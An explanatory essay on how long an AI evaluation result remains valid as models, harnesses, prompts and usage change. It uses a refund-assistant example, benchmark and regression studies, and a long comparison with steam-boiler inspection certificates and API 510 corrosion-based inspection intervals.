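# How long an AI test result stays valid after model updates and changes of context

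## What exactly does an AI test result describe?

In an AI test, or evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, grades its responses and reports a score, usually the share of tasks it got right or wrong. Developers use these scores to compare models, and companies use them to decide what to buy or release. Most of the systems tested contain a large language model, a program that produces text from the text it receives. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets in training.

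An AI test takes place on one day, but people rely on the result for months. During that time, the supplier replaces the model, the company using it rewrites its instructions, and customers begin to ask for different things. Steam boiler inspectors handled a similar problem by issuing certificates that commonly lasted a year. Whether a fixed period makes sense for an AI system depends first on what the test result describes.

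### The four parts of a result

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI assistant to handle refund requests. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order and fetches the relevant passage of the returns policy, then pays the refund, refuses it or hands the case to an employee. On 1 October 2026, the retailer ran the assistant on 3,000 requests and found 30 errors, a failure rate of 1%. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true failure rates that fit this count, is about 0.7% to 1.4%.

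"The assistant fails 1% of the time" is a poor summary of this result because it leaves out four things that the 1% depends on. The first is the configuration, which is everything that shapes the system's behaviour, from the weights to the wording of the retailer's instructions. The others are the conditions of use (who sends requests and what they ask for), the measure of success, and the date. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes much the same elements from the older discipline of software reliability. Engineers in that field call the conditions of use an operational profile (how often each kind of request occurs) and the measure an oracle (the procedure that decides whether a failure happened).

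An AI system's accuracy can vary widely with how it is used, even when the system itself stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Users who asked nine of the easier questions for every harder one would see about 87% correct answers, while users with the reverse mix would see about 59%, and both figures would be equally valid results for GPT-4o.

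The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. If 20 of the retailer's 30 errors were refusals of refunds that customers deserved, and 10 were payments that the policy forbade, a finance department that counts only lost money would report a failure rate of 0.33% from the same answers. The people or programs that judge the answers also make mistakes, and Zhao warns against mistaking a change of judge or scoring rules for a change in the service.

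The date of a test stands in for whatever the tester could not see or did not write down. The retailer knows its own instructions but not which version of the provider's safety filter was running on 1 October, and the date is the only information it has about that. The essay *Version Drift* describes an evaluation as "a dated observation, not a permanent property certificate", and recommends that testers record the exact model identifier, instructions, settings, document versions and scoring code along with the day.

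The interval of 0.7% to 1.4% reflects none of this. Its calculation follows the simplest case Zhao sets out, which assumes that the 3,000 requests are independent draws from the real mix of requests, that the configuration stays fixed, and that the judge is accurate. If many of the requests came from the same few customers, an interval that accounted for this would be wider. The width also doesn't depend on whether or when the provider later replaces the model.

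### What makes up a configuration, and who can change it

Four parties can alter the assistant. The model provider trains the model. A hosting company, which may be the provider itself or a cloud company such as Amazon, runs the model on its computers. The operator, here the retailer, builds the assistant and offers it to the public. The user is the customer who types the request. The table lists, for each component, a change that the retailer could plausibly encounter within a year of its test.

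| Component | Who can change it | What might happen to the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Provider; operator, by choosing another model | The provider retires the model and the retailer moves to its successor |
| Serving software, which runs the weights | Provider or hosting company | A faster version replaces the old one |
| System prompt: standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes | Operator | After complaints, the retailer adds a line about being generous in doubtful cases |
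| Settings, such as how long the model reasons before answering | Operator; provider, through the defaults; in some products the user | The retailer cuts reasoning time to save money |
| Tools: programs that the model can call | Operator; provider, for built-in tools | The assistant gains the power to issue vouchers |
| Retrieval sources: documents from which the system fetches text | Operator, or whoever edits the documents | The return window shrinks from 30 days to 14 |
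| Memory of earlier exchanges | Operator; user, through what he or she writes | The assistant starts to recall a customer's past claims |
| Filters on what goes in and comes out | Provider, hosting company or operator | A new filter blocks messages about medical products |
| Routing: software that decides which model or machine handles a request | Provider, hosting company or operator | Short requests go to a cheaper model |

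Several of these components are part of the harness, the software around a model that supplies its context, runs its tools and determines when it stops. Operators often write their own harness, but they can also rent one. OpenAI released such a service in September 2026. On 30 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it changed how the service shortens long conversations by default. Operators who had kept the default setting then had a slightly different system, even though they had changed nothing themselves.

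The provider's changes are harder for a tester to deal with than the operator's, because the operator at least knows when it has edited its own prompt. Some provider changes are probably harmless. In February 2026 OpenAI made two models about 40% faster by reworking the software that runs them, and stated that the weights had not changed. Other changes directly affect test results. On 25 September OpenAI repaired a fault in the way GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, three days after releasing them. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The change would have affected a refund assistant that looks at photographs of damaged goods.

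The retailer may also open a shop in a second country or face a rush of returns after Christmas. These events change the conditions of use but not the configuration.

### Snapshots and aliases

The name an operator's software uses to call a model largely determines whether the weights can change without the operator's knowledge. Some names refer to a snapshot, a model version that the provider says it will keep fixed. These names usually contain a date, as in gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. Other names are aliases, which the provider may point to a different version at any time. Google Cloud, for instance, offers aliases that automatically switch to the newest stable version of its Gemini model.

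OpenAI uses the alias chat-latest for the newest model in its ChatGPT product. It introduced the alias on 5 May 2026 and logged further releases under it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, an average of one every 41 days. If the retailer had built its assistant on chat-latest, its test of 1 October would have described the current model for six days, until the 7 October release. OpenAI recommends other models for commercial use, so suppose the retailer chose a snapshot instead.

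A customer that wanted a snapshot would need to check that it had one, because the form of a model's name doesn't show whether it refers to a snapshot or an alias. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent dated version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot although it has no date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* has a single list of "snapshots and aliases" that contains only the undated name gpt-5.6-sol, so a customer cannot tell from the list which of the two it is.

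Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the configuration. Anthropic promises that the weights behind each identifier will stay constant, but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the model's probabilities). It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor, but publishes no measurement alongside that claim that would let a customer check it.

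Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company withdraws a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews, though safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these. The original GPT-5 snapshot, dated 7 August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. An operator who adopted it five months after release would have less than a year to use it.

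### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, published scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra that showed how much the configuration can matter. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that human testers can solve all of the games.

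Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two harnesses differ. The Standard harness gives models from every provider the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the earlier part of a conversation when it grows too long (compaction).

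The two headline figures also come from different reasoning effort settings, 62.7% from the highest and 99.9% from a lower one. The full results allow a cleaner comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

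At equal effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the other. ARC Prize scores a single run, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% is too small to mean much. Chance is very unlikely to explain gaps of 36 points or more that are all in the same direction.

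OpenAI had already identified a likely mechanism in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

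OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, and it urges evaluators to use the settings of its own products. ARC Prize uses the plainer harness because a shared interface makes models from different companies comparable. I see no need to choose between the figures, because they are useful for different purposes. The Provider Adapter column is more informative for a company that will run Astra with OpenAI's own context features, and the Standard column for a buyer who wants to rank providers on equal terms.

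A score can mislead when people report it without its configuration. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had printed that comparison itself. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large advance, but smaller than the comparison suggested.

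A harness that helps a model score well on one task does not guarantee a similar score on new tasks either. The Decoder reported a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### A past fact, a prediction and a certificate

"The assistant made 30 errors in 3,000 requests on 1 October 2026" is a statement about the past. If the retailer counted correctly, it will always be true, even after the provider has switched the model off. "The assistant will get about one refund in a hundred wrong this week" is a prediction about the current system, and the evidence for it can become outdated overnight. A certificate is an issuer's assurance to people who were not at the test that they may act on the result without repeating the test.

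From here on, "valid" refers to the prediction. A result is valid for as long as it gives good grounds for a claim about today's system in today's use. This follows a long-standing view in educational and psychological testing that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Reynolds (2026) applies this view to AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* and treats the step from observed to unobserved cases as an inference that needs its own evidence. A finding supports a further claim only if the two match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence covers the differences.

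The original data can do little to meet this demand. Reynolds borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations always fit conflicting predictions about new cases. The retailer's 3,000 cases fit the claim that the assistant fails 1% of the time, but they fit equally well the claim that it fails 1% of the time until the return window changes and 6% afterwards. More cases from before the change would not help to choose between the two claims.

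An invalid result is not necessarily wrong. The failure rate may well still be 1% after the retailer edits its prompt. Reynolds distinguishes claims that evidence supports, claims that evidence defeats and claims that remain unresolved, and an old result usually becomes unresolved first. The retailer can then return it to the supported group by showing that the edit does not affect refund decisions, which may take far less work than a full new test.

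A certificate also raises the questions of who is responsible for it and who must withdraw it when its grounds no longer hold. ARC Prize lets the makers of verified submissions display a badge, but only beside the verified score. Its badge guidelines contain no expiry date, which is reasonable for a mark that attests to a past score on a published program. Customers would read a badge on the refund assistant as applying to the refund they are requesting today. Without an expiry date, the badge could stay up after the provider had replaced the model, beside a score that was still accurate for 1 October.

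## Why could a boiler certificate last a year?

Boiler certificates normally expired, unlike the badge on a benchmark score. A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire heats water under pressure. If the wall fails, much of the water turns to steam at once and the vessel bursts. According to HSB, an American inspection and insurance company, boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days in the 1850s. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,800 people.

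HSB opened the following year as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its founders reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept it. The insurance also gave customers some assurance about the quality of the inspection, since the company stood to pay if its inspector missed a fault. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a 1916 paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, traces the practice of combining inspection with insurance to England. An association formed in Manchester in 1855 inspected boilers but did not cover losses, and in 1859 another company became the first to add an insurance policy.

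### What the inspectors found

In February 1869 Hartford's inspectors examined 332 boilers. That April, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous, and four boilers beyond repair. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and broke through it. Others found safety valves that had rusted shut or carried too much weight. A safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and extra weight on its lever lets the pressure climb past that limit.

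Twenty years later the company was inspecting many more boilers. *The Locomotive*, Hartford Steam Boiler's own journal, reported that inspectors visited 9,204 boilers in November 1889 and found 8,746 defects, 681 of them dangerous. Both months had roughly one dangerous defect for every 13 boilers. The comparison is imprecise because one boiler could have several defects and the company may have changed what it counted as dangerous.

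The customer received a description of the boiler's condition on a particular day. In a report by Hartford Steam Boiler (1907), inspector T. P. Ware recorded that on 11 October two boilers had no scale, corrosion or pitting inside, their bracing was sound and their seams showed no distress.

According to Fitch, the inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them, about 12%, as dangerous. The table combines his 23 categories into four groups.

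| Kind of defect | Found | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sediment, scale, grooving and corrosion | 100,914 | 5,621 | 6% |
| Defective or leaking tubes | 25,826 | 8,158 | 32% |
| Faulty gauges, safety valves and drain fittings; low water | 20,948 | 4,413 | 21% |
| Plates, seams, rivets, braces, settings and miscellaneous | 31,304 | 3,885 | 12% |

Sediment, scale and corrosion, which usually build up over months or years, account for 56% of all the defects but only 25% of the dangerous ones. Tubes were the largest source of dangerous defects, and some of those may also have developed slowly, but Fitch's category doesn't specify the fault. The faults in the third row can appear between one shift and the next, for example when a pump stops and the water level drops, or when someone hangs another weight on the safety valve.

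These counts show that inspectors found a great deal to repair, but not how many explosions they prevented. Fitch states that inspection reduced losses but doesn't compare inspected boilers with similar uninspected ones. His nearest comparison involves locomotive boilers, which were mostly uninsured and had a very poor accident record. Explosions fell noticeably after the federal Interstate Commerce Commission began to supervise the boilers' design, construction and inspection. Because the Commission took on all three together, we can't tell how much inspection contributed to the fall.

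### Wear, law and the annual premium

A year is a sensible interval for a fault that takes several years to become dangerous. An annual inspection protects much less against an overloaded valve, because it catches the problem only if someone has overloaded the valve beforehand. Wear is also unlikely to explain some of the explosions. On 12 November 1889, for example, the boiler of a new locomotive just out of the Denver workshops exploded on the engine's first trip to Trinidad, Colorado.

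Fitch's account of the company's pricing suggests that money influenced the interval. The founders charged yearly premiums of 1% to 1.5% of the insured sum, with a minimum of $30. They had a little English experience to draw on, but Fitch thinks they relied mostly on their own judgement of how premiums, inspection costs and probable losses would balance. He mentions no measured rate of corrosion.

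In his example, a plant with two boilers paid $40 a year for $4,000 of cover. By 1916, the company spent about half of its premium income on inspection. If the same share applied to this plant, the company had $20 a year to inspect both boilers, and doubling the number of inspections would have used up the whole premium, leaving nothing for claims.

The company also kept its costs down by doing only a partial inspection on many visits. In November 1889 its inspectors examined both the inside and the outside of only 39% of the boilers they visited. An internal inspection is also expensive for the owner, who has to shut the boiler down and drain it, and it can do some harm. The American Petroleum Institute's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code* (API 510, 2006) advises anyone planning an internal inspection to consider the risks of shutdown and restart, and the corrosion that air and moisture can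 cause once the vessel is open.

Some places required annual boiler inspections by law before Hartford had much experience of its own. According to the company's report in Scientific American, state and municipal laws in 1869 required only a hydraulic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure. This shows whether the boiler can hold that pressure on the day of the test, but not how much metal it has left. Hartford's inspectors found many badly corroded boilers in places that enforced annual inspection. The company had a commercial interest in finding fault with official inspections, but its objection was sound because the annual test didn't measure wear.

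Legal periods still differ by state and type of equipment. According to a compilation by the National Board, an American organisation of boiler inspectors, Alabama and Alaska issue 12-month certificates for power boilers and 24-month certificates for low-pressure heating boilers. The longer period fits Fitch's observation that heating boilers caused smaller losses. Maine Legislature's *Inspection required; certificates issued* allows up to 14 months for boilers and 38 for other pressure vessels. The two extra months probably give inspectors some room in their schedules, since steel presumably corrodes no more slowly in Maine than in Alabama.

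Boiler walls wore slowly enough that a one-year certificate was reasonable, but nine or fifteen months would have been reasonable too. Twelve months was probably chosen more because of the law and the annual insurance premium.

### Calculating an interval from measured wear

Modern inspectors who know how fast a wall is thinning can set a better inspection interval than the customary one. The American Petroleum Institute sets out the method for vessels in refineries and chemical plants, which differ from the steam boilers that Hartford inspected but also lose metal.

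The inspector measures the thickness of the wall at a marked point, returns some years later and measures the same point again. The loss divided by the years between the two measurements is the corrosion rate. The remaining life follows from it:

Remaining life = (measured thickness − required thickness) ÷ corrosion rate

The required thickness is the thinnest metal that can safely hold the pressure. Engineers calculate it from the vessel's design. The next internal inspection must take place within half the vessel's remaining life or ten years, whichever is shorter.

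Suppose a wall measures 0.500 inches, the vessel requires 0.375 inches, and corrosion removes 0.010 inches a year. The wall has 0.125 inches to spare, which will last 12.5 years, so the next inspection is due within half that time, or 6.25 years. The table shows the result for other rates.

| Corrosion rate (inches a year) | Remaining life | Half of remaining life | Longest interval allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
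| 0.005 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 10 years |
| 0.010 | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | 6.25 years |
| 0.020 | 6.25 years | about 3.1 years | about 3.1 years |
| 0.040 | about 3.1 years | about 1.6 years | 2 years |

The ten-year cap applies in the first row. Without it, a measured rate of 0.001 inches a year would postpone the next inspection for half the remaining life, or more than 62 years, which is a long time to rely on two thickness readings.

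Halving the remaining life allows for error in the measured corrosion rate. If corrosion in the second row were twice as fast as the inspector measured, the wall would lose 0.125 inches in 6.25 years and reach its required thickness on the day of the next inspection. The code requires the same margin when engineers set the pressure allowed in a corroding vessel. They use the measured thickness minus twice the loss expected before the next inspection, which in the example is 0.500 − 2 × (0.010 × 6.25) = 0.375 inches.

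The last row of the table follows a special rule for vessels with less than four years of remaining life. The interval may equal the whole remaining life, up to two years. A vessel with exactly two years left could therefore run until its wall reached the required thickness, with no margin if the wall thinned faster than expected. The rule spares owners some very frequent shutdowns, but it reduces the margin for the vessels closest to their limit.

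The inspection interval depends heavily on which corrosion rate the inspector uses. Suppose the wall has lost 0.100 inches over ten years, including 0.040 in the last two. The ten-year average of 0.010 inches a year gives an interval of 6.25 years, while the recent rate of 0.020 gives about 3.1. The code requires the inspector to consult a corrosion specialist and select the rate that best reflects current conditions. A new vessel has no history, so the owner can use a rate from vessels in similar service, from experience or from published data. If none of these gives a probable rate, the inspector must measure the corrosion after about 1,000 hours of operation, or six weeks of continuous running.

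Owners can exceed the ten-year limit if they carry out a risk-based assessment, which an engineer and an inspector must review at least every ten years. Under a later version of the code, reproduced in SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, owners can also skip the internal inspection due at half the remaining life if inspectors can monitor the thinning from outside.

### How California grants more time

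California still requires an internal and an external boiler inspection every year by default, but some owners can qualify for a longer interval. Under section 770 of the state's boiler safety orders, *Boilers Subject to Annual Inspection* (California Department of Industrial Relations), a boiler that supplies a single turbine in a power plant may go 18 months between internal inspections.

Companies with superior maintenance programmes can apply for up to 36 months, or 72 months for boilers in which the heat cannot damage the metal. The applicant must show from the history of the boiler or a similar installation that scaling, corrosion, erosion and overheating have caused no significant deterioration. It must also set reference points for measuring wall thickness and keep water chemistry records, including a summary of weekly tests.

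Inspectors still examine a boiler that has a longer interval between internal inspections. The first permit expires after a year, and an inspector must then examine the boiler from outside and review its operating logs and water records before issuing a temporary permit of up to six months. A boiler on the 36-month schedule needs at least four external inspections between internal inspections. Beyond 24 months, the owner must also have a programme for checking corrosion points while the boiler is running.

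California thus requires evidence about the particular boiler, or a close equivalent, before it relaxes the default, and it replaces some expensive inspections with cheaper checks. The American Petroleum Institute follows a similar principle for safety valves. If an inspector finds a valve stuck or heavily fouled, the owner must shorten the interval unless a review shows the valve will work reliably on the current schedule.

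### When a certificate ended early

A boiler certificate limited pressure as well as time. Maine requires each certificate to specify the maximum pressure, and the owner must post it under glass in the boiler or engine room. Until the early 1880s, Hartford's premium also rose with the permitted pressure, so the two-boiler plant that paid $40 at 80 pounds per square inch could have paid up to $60 at a higher pressure.

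Raising the pressure can shorten a vessel's remaining life even if the wall has lost no more metal. For a thin-walled cylinder, the required thickness rises roughly in proportion to the pressure. If the owner in the earlier example raised the pressure by 10%, the required thickness would rise from 0.375 to about 0.41 inches. The remaining life would fall from 12.5 years to less than nine, and the inspection interval from 6.25 years to about 4.4. The American Petroleum Institute therefore requires a new interval when the maximum pressure, the contents or the operating temperatures change.

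Boiler repairs also require an inspector's approval. Virginia Administrative Code's *Repairs and alterations* requires an owner to notify an inspector before any repair, and the inspector or the inspector's agency must find the completed work acceptable. Only certified organisations may alter a boiler, and they must send a report to the state's chief inspector.

Without a definition of an alteration, these rules would require an inspection for every new bolt. The petroleum code defines an alteration as a physical change whose design implications affect the vessel's ability to contain pressure beyond what its existing documents describe. Replacing a part with a comparable one doesn't count, and neither does adding a reinforced nozzle no larger than the existing ones. An alteration normally requires a pressure test, which is not part of a routine inspection.

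Moving a boiler could also end its approval. The US Navy requires inspectors to examine portable boilers inside and out and recertify them each time the boilers are moved. The petroleum code requires a full inspection of a refinery or chemical vessel before reuse if both its owner and its location have changed. Under the locomotive boiler rules that Farm Collector reprints, inspectors had to examine the interior whenever workers making repairs had removed enough of the flues (the tubes that carry hot gas through the water) to allow it. Railways had to remove all the flues at least once every four years in any case.

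In Maine, state inspectors may suspend a boiler's certificate at any time before it expires if they believe that continued operation would threaten public safety. An insurance company's authorised inspector has the same power over boilers the company insures.

Insurers can suspend their own cover too. The standard equipment policy from the Insurance Services Office (2011), which drafts policy wording for American insurers, lets any representative of the insurer who finds equipment in or exposed to a dangerous condition suspend cover immediately. This only requires delivering or mailing a written notice. The owner gets back the unused part of the premium, but cover resumes only when the insurer formally amends the policy. In Alaska, the state must also be notified of any suspension for dangerous conditions.

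That wording is modern, but as early as 1869 Hartford reported that it had insured no boiler until the owner had put it in good repair. In 1888 the company arranged a preliminary inspection for a Pennsylvania firm, Messrs. Groetzinger, but the firm's boilers exploded a few days before the inspection was due. The firm sued for $10,000, although it had neither paid a premium nor signed an application, and the judge dismissed the case.

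### Why the calculation works for steel

Corrosion suits this kind of calculation because it usually removes metal gradually, and an inspector can measure the same spot again years later. But the petroleum code warns that statistical estimates of remaining life may not apply where corrosion is severe in random places. The calculation suits crack-like flaws less well because a crack can grow without thinning the rest of the wall, so the code refers them to an engineer or corrosion specialist.

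The calculation also depends on how much metal the vessel can lose before it fails, which engineers can work out in advance from the pressure, the material and the vessel's shape. The operator of an AI system would have to choose a limit, such as the largest acceptable share of wrong refunds, before it could calculate a re-test date in the same way.

Rules about alterations work because most alterations are hard to miss. Someone has to shut the boiler down and cut or weld the metal, usually on the owner's orders, and the work leaves marks that an inspector can find later. Overloading a safety valve requires none of this work, and Hartford's inspectors found 1,489 overloaded valves in 1915. A provider's change to the refund assistant's safety filter can be even harder for the retailer to notice.

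## How much do results change when the model is updated?

Updating a language model with further training can change its results on tasks the developer did not intend to affect. The model uses the same weights for very different tasks, so an adjustment that improves one kind of answer can make another worse.

### How a provider changes a model

The biggest change is a new model with newly trained weights. Developers also fine-tune existing models, which means training them further, for example on good answers or users' ratings. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights less.

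A provider can also compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits. The compressed model needs less memory and costs less to run, but the rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next word, so a different word occasionally becomes the most likely. New serving software can have a similar effect even when the stored weights stay the same. When a provider retires a version, its customers have to move to another one, usually the successor, by the provider's deadline.

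Compression tends to look harmless on average, but Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a tiny average loss can still do damage if it falls mostly on rare cases with serious consequences. They report no measurements. For the refund assistant, three extra failures in 3,000 requests would raise the failure rate from 1% to 1.1%, well inside the interval of 0.7% to 1.4%, even if all three were large payments to fraudsters.

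### What an average leaves out

Suppose the retailer moves its assistant to a new version of the model and reruns the same 3,000 requests. Both versions fail 30 of them, so the failure rate is still 1%. But only 10 of the failed requests are the same. The new version fails 20 requests that the old one got right, and these regressions don't change the failure rate because the new version also fixes 20 of the old failures.

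The failure rate alone doesn't reveal how many regressions there are:

| Failures the two versions share | Regressions | Fixes | Requests that changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 (1.3%) |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 (2.0%) |

In every row, both versions fail exactly 1% of requests.

The retailer may care which requests changed. The old version's 30 errors were 20 wrong refusals and 10 wrong payments. If the new version makes 10 wrong refusals and 20 wrong payments, the failure rate stays at 1%, but the rate of wrong payments, which the finance department watches, doubles from 0.33% to 0.67%.

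Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for this kind of change, the probability that a request drawn from the system's normal use gets a different outcome from the new version than from the old:

Share of changed outcomes = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

The refund assistant can pay, refuse or hand the case to an employee. If each request has one correct outcome, the 20 regressions and 20 fixes all count as changes. Some of the 10 shared failures may count too, since the old version might have wrongly refused a refund where the new one wrongly hands the case over. The share of requests whose outcome changed is therefore between 40 and 50 in 3,000, or 1.3% to 1.7%. A change isn't necessarily for the worse, and the statistic doesn't count errors that leave the outcome the same, such as when both versions pay the refund but the new one tells the customer the wrong amount.

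Researchers also report regressions as a share of the cases that the old version got right. In the example, that share is 20 in 2,970 (0.67%), almost the same as 20 in 3,000. The two shares differ much more when the old version was often wrong.

### Measurements on recent models

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Each model graded from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query, and the researchers counted how often its grade exactly matched a human assessor's. They kept the prompt (the model's instructions) fixed and changed only the model. The table gives some of the results for a prompt that asks for the grade directly, on two sets of queries from 2019 and 2020.

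| Update | Accuracy, 2019 set | Accuracy, 2020 set | Regressions, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 59.5% to 48.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |

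The last column needs a correction. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right, but that can't be correct. Losing 28% of at most 60.3% would lower accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and it fell by at least 20. The figures fit if 28.0% is a share of all the grades. In that case, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right, which is more than the 28% the paper reports. By the same reasoning, about one correct grade in twenty became wrong in the small update from Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash.

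The effect of updating to GPT-5 Mini depended on the prompt. Yu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate prompt, in which the model checks the passage against a fixed list of questions and the answers determine the grade. With that prompt, the same update raised accuracy from 39.0% to 45.1% on the 2019 set and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the 2020 set. The retailer therefore can't infer much about how its own prompt will perform from a provider's announcement that a new model scores higher on benchmarks.

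Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the regression rate was 11.5% with the elaborate prompt and 4.8% with the direct one. Yu and colleagues suspect that a small shift at any one step can change the final grade. In 18.3% of the classified regressions for the elaborate prompt, the newer model reasoned correctly but then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash did the classifying, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

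Some updates improved results consistently. Gemini Flash Lite and Llama improved with each release on both sets of queries and with both prompts. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied six updates of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that average accuracy rose in all six, by 4 to 29 percentage points.

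An update that improves a model can also introduce new errors. Sheng and Lu tested five updates between models of comparable strength on 164 programming problems. In each update, the newer model failed between 10 and 17 problems that the older one had solved. No older model had solved more than 125 problems, so every update lost at least 8% of the correct solutions. New mistakes can also appear on easy questions. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

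Customers could see all of these updates. Similar changes can happen without a new name when customers use an alias, a name that the developer can point at updated versions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the tests.

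These changes don't follow a predictable rate, as corrosion can. On the 2019 queries, Gemini Flash gained 4.9 points with one update and 0.7 with the next, then lost 3.3 and gained 1.6. A tester who had measured the first two changes would have had no reason to expect the third. Google released the last four of these five versions within three and a half months.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

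The best-known study of model updates is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. The researchers asked both versions of each model the same questions and used a setting that keeps random variation low.

Their most famous result concerned prime numbers. In the first figures to circulate, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, soon pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would score 100% and one that always guessed "composite" would score zero. In their view, the March version mostly guessed "prime", the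 June version mostly guessed "composite", and neither could do the task.

Chen and colleagues' revised test has 500 prime and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The critics were right about June, when the model called almost 99% of the numbers composite and so scored close to chance. Their account of March is less convincing, because giving the same answer every time would score only 50% on this test.

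The prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March but about four in June, because the June version skipped the steps and wrote only the answer. Without the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6%, so most of its lead over the June version came from following that instruction. GPT-3.5's score rose from 49.6% to 76.2% while GPT-4's fell.

A change of format explains another apparent drop. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting quotation marks around its code for display, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed.

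In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence its capability had declined, since slightly different prompts could bring the capability out. This conclusion is fair for the code results and plausible for the prime-number results, but it would not have helped a company that had tested GPT-4 in March and kept the same prompt. Far fewer programs would have worked in June if the company's software ran the code exactly as GPT-4 returned it, though the update would have been an improvement if the software already removed the extra marks.

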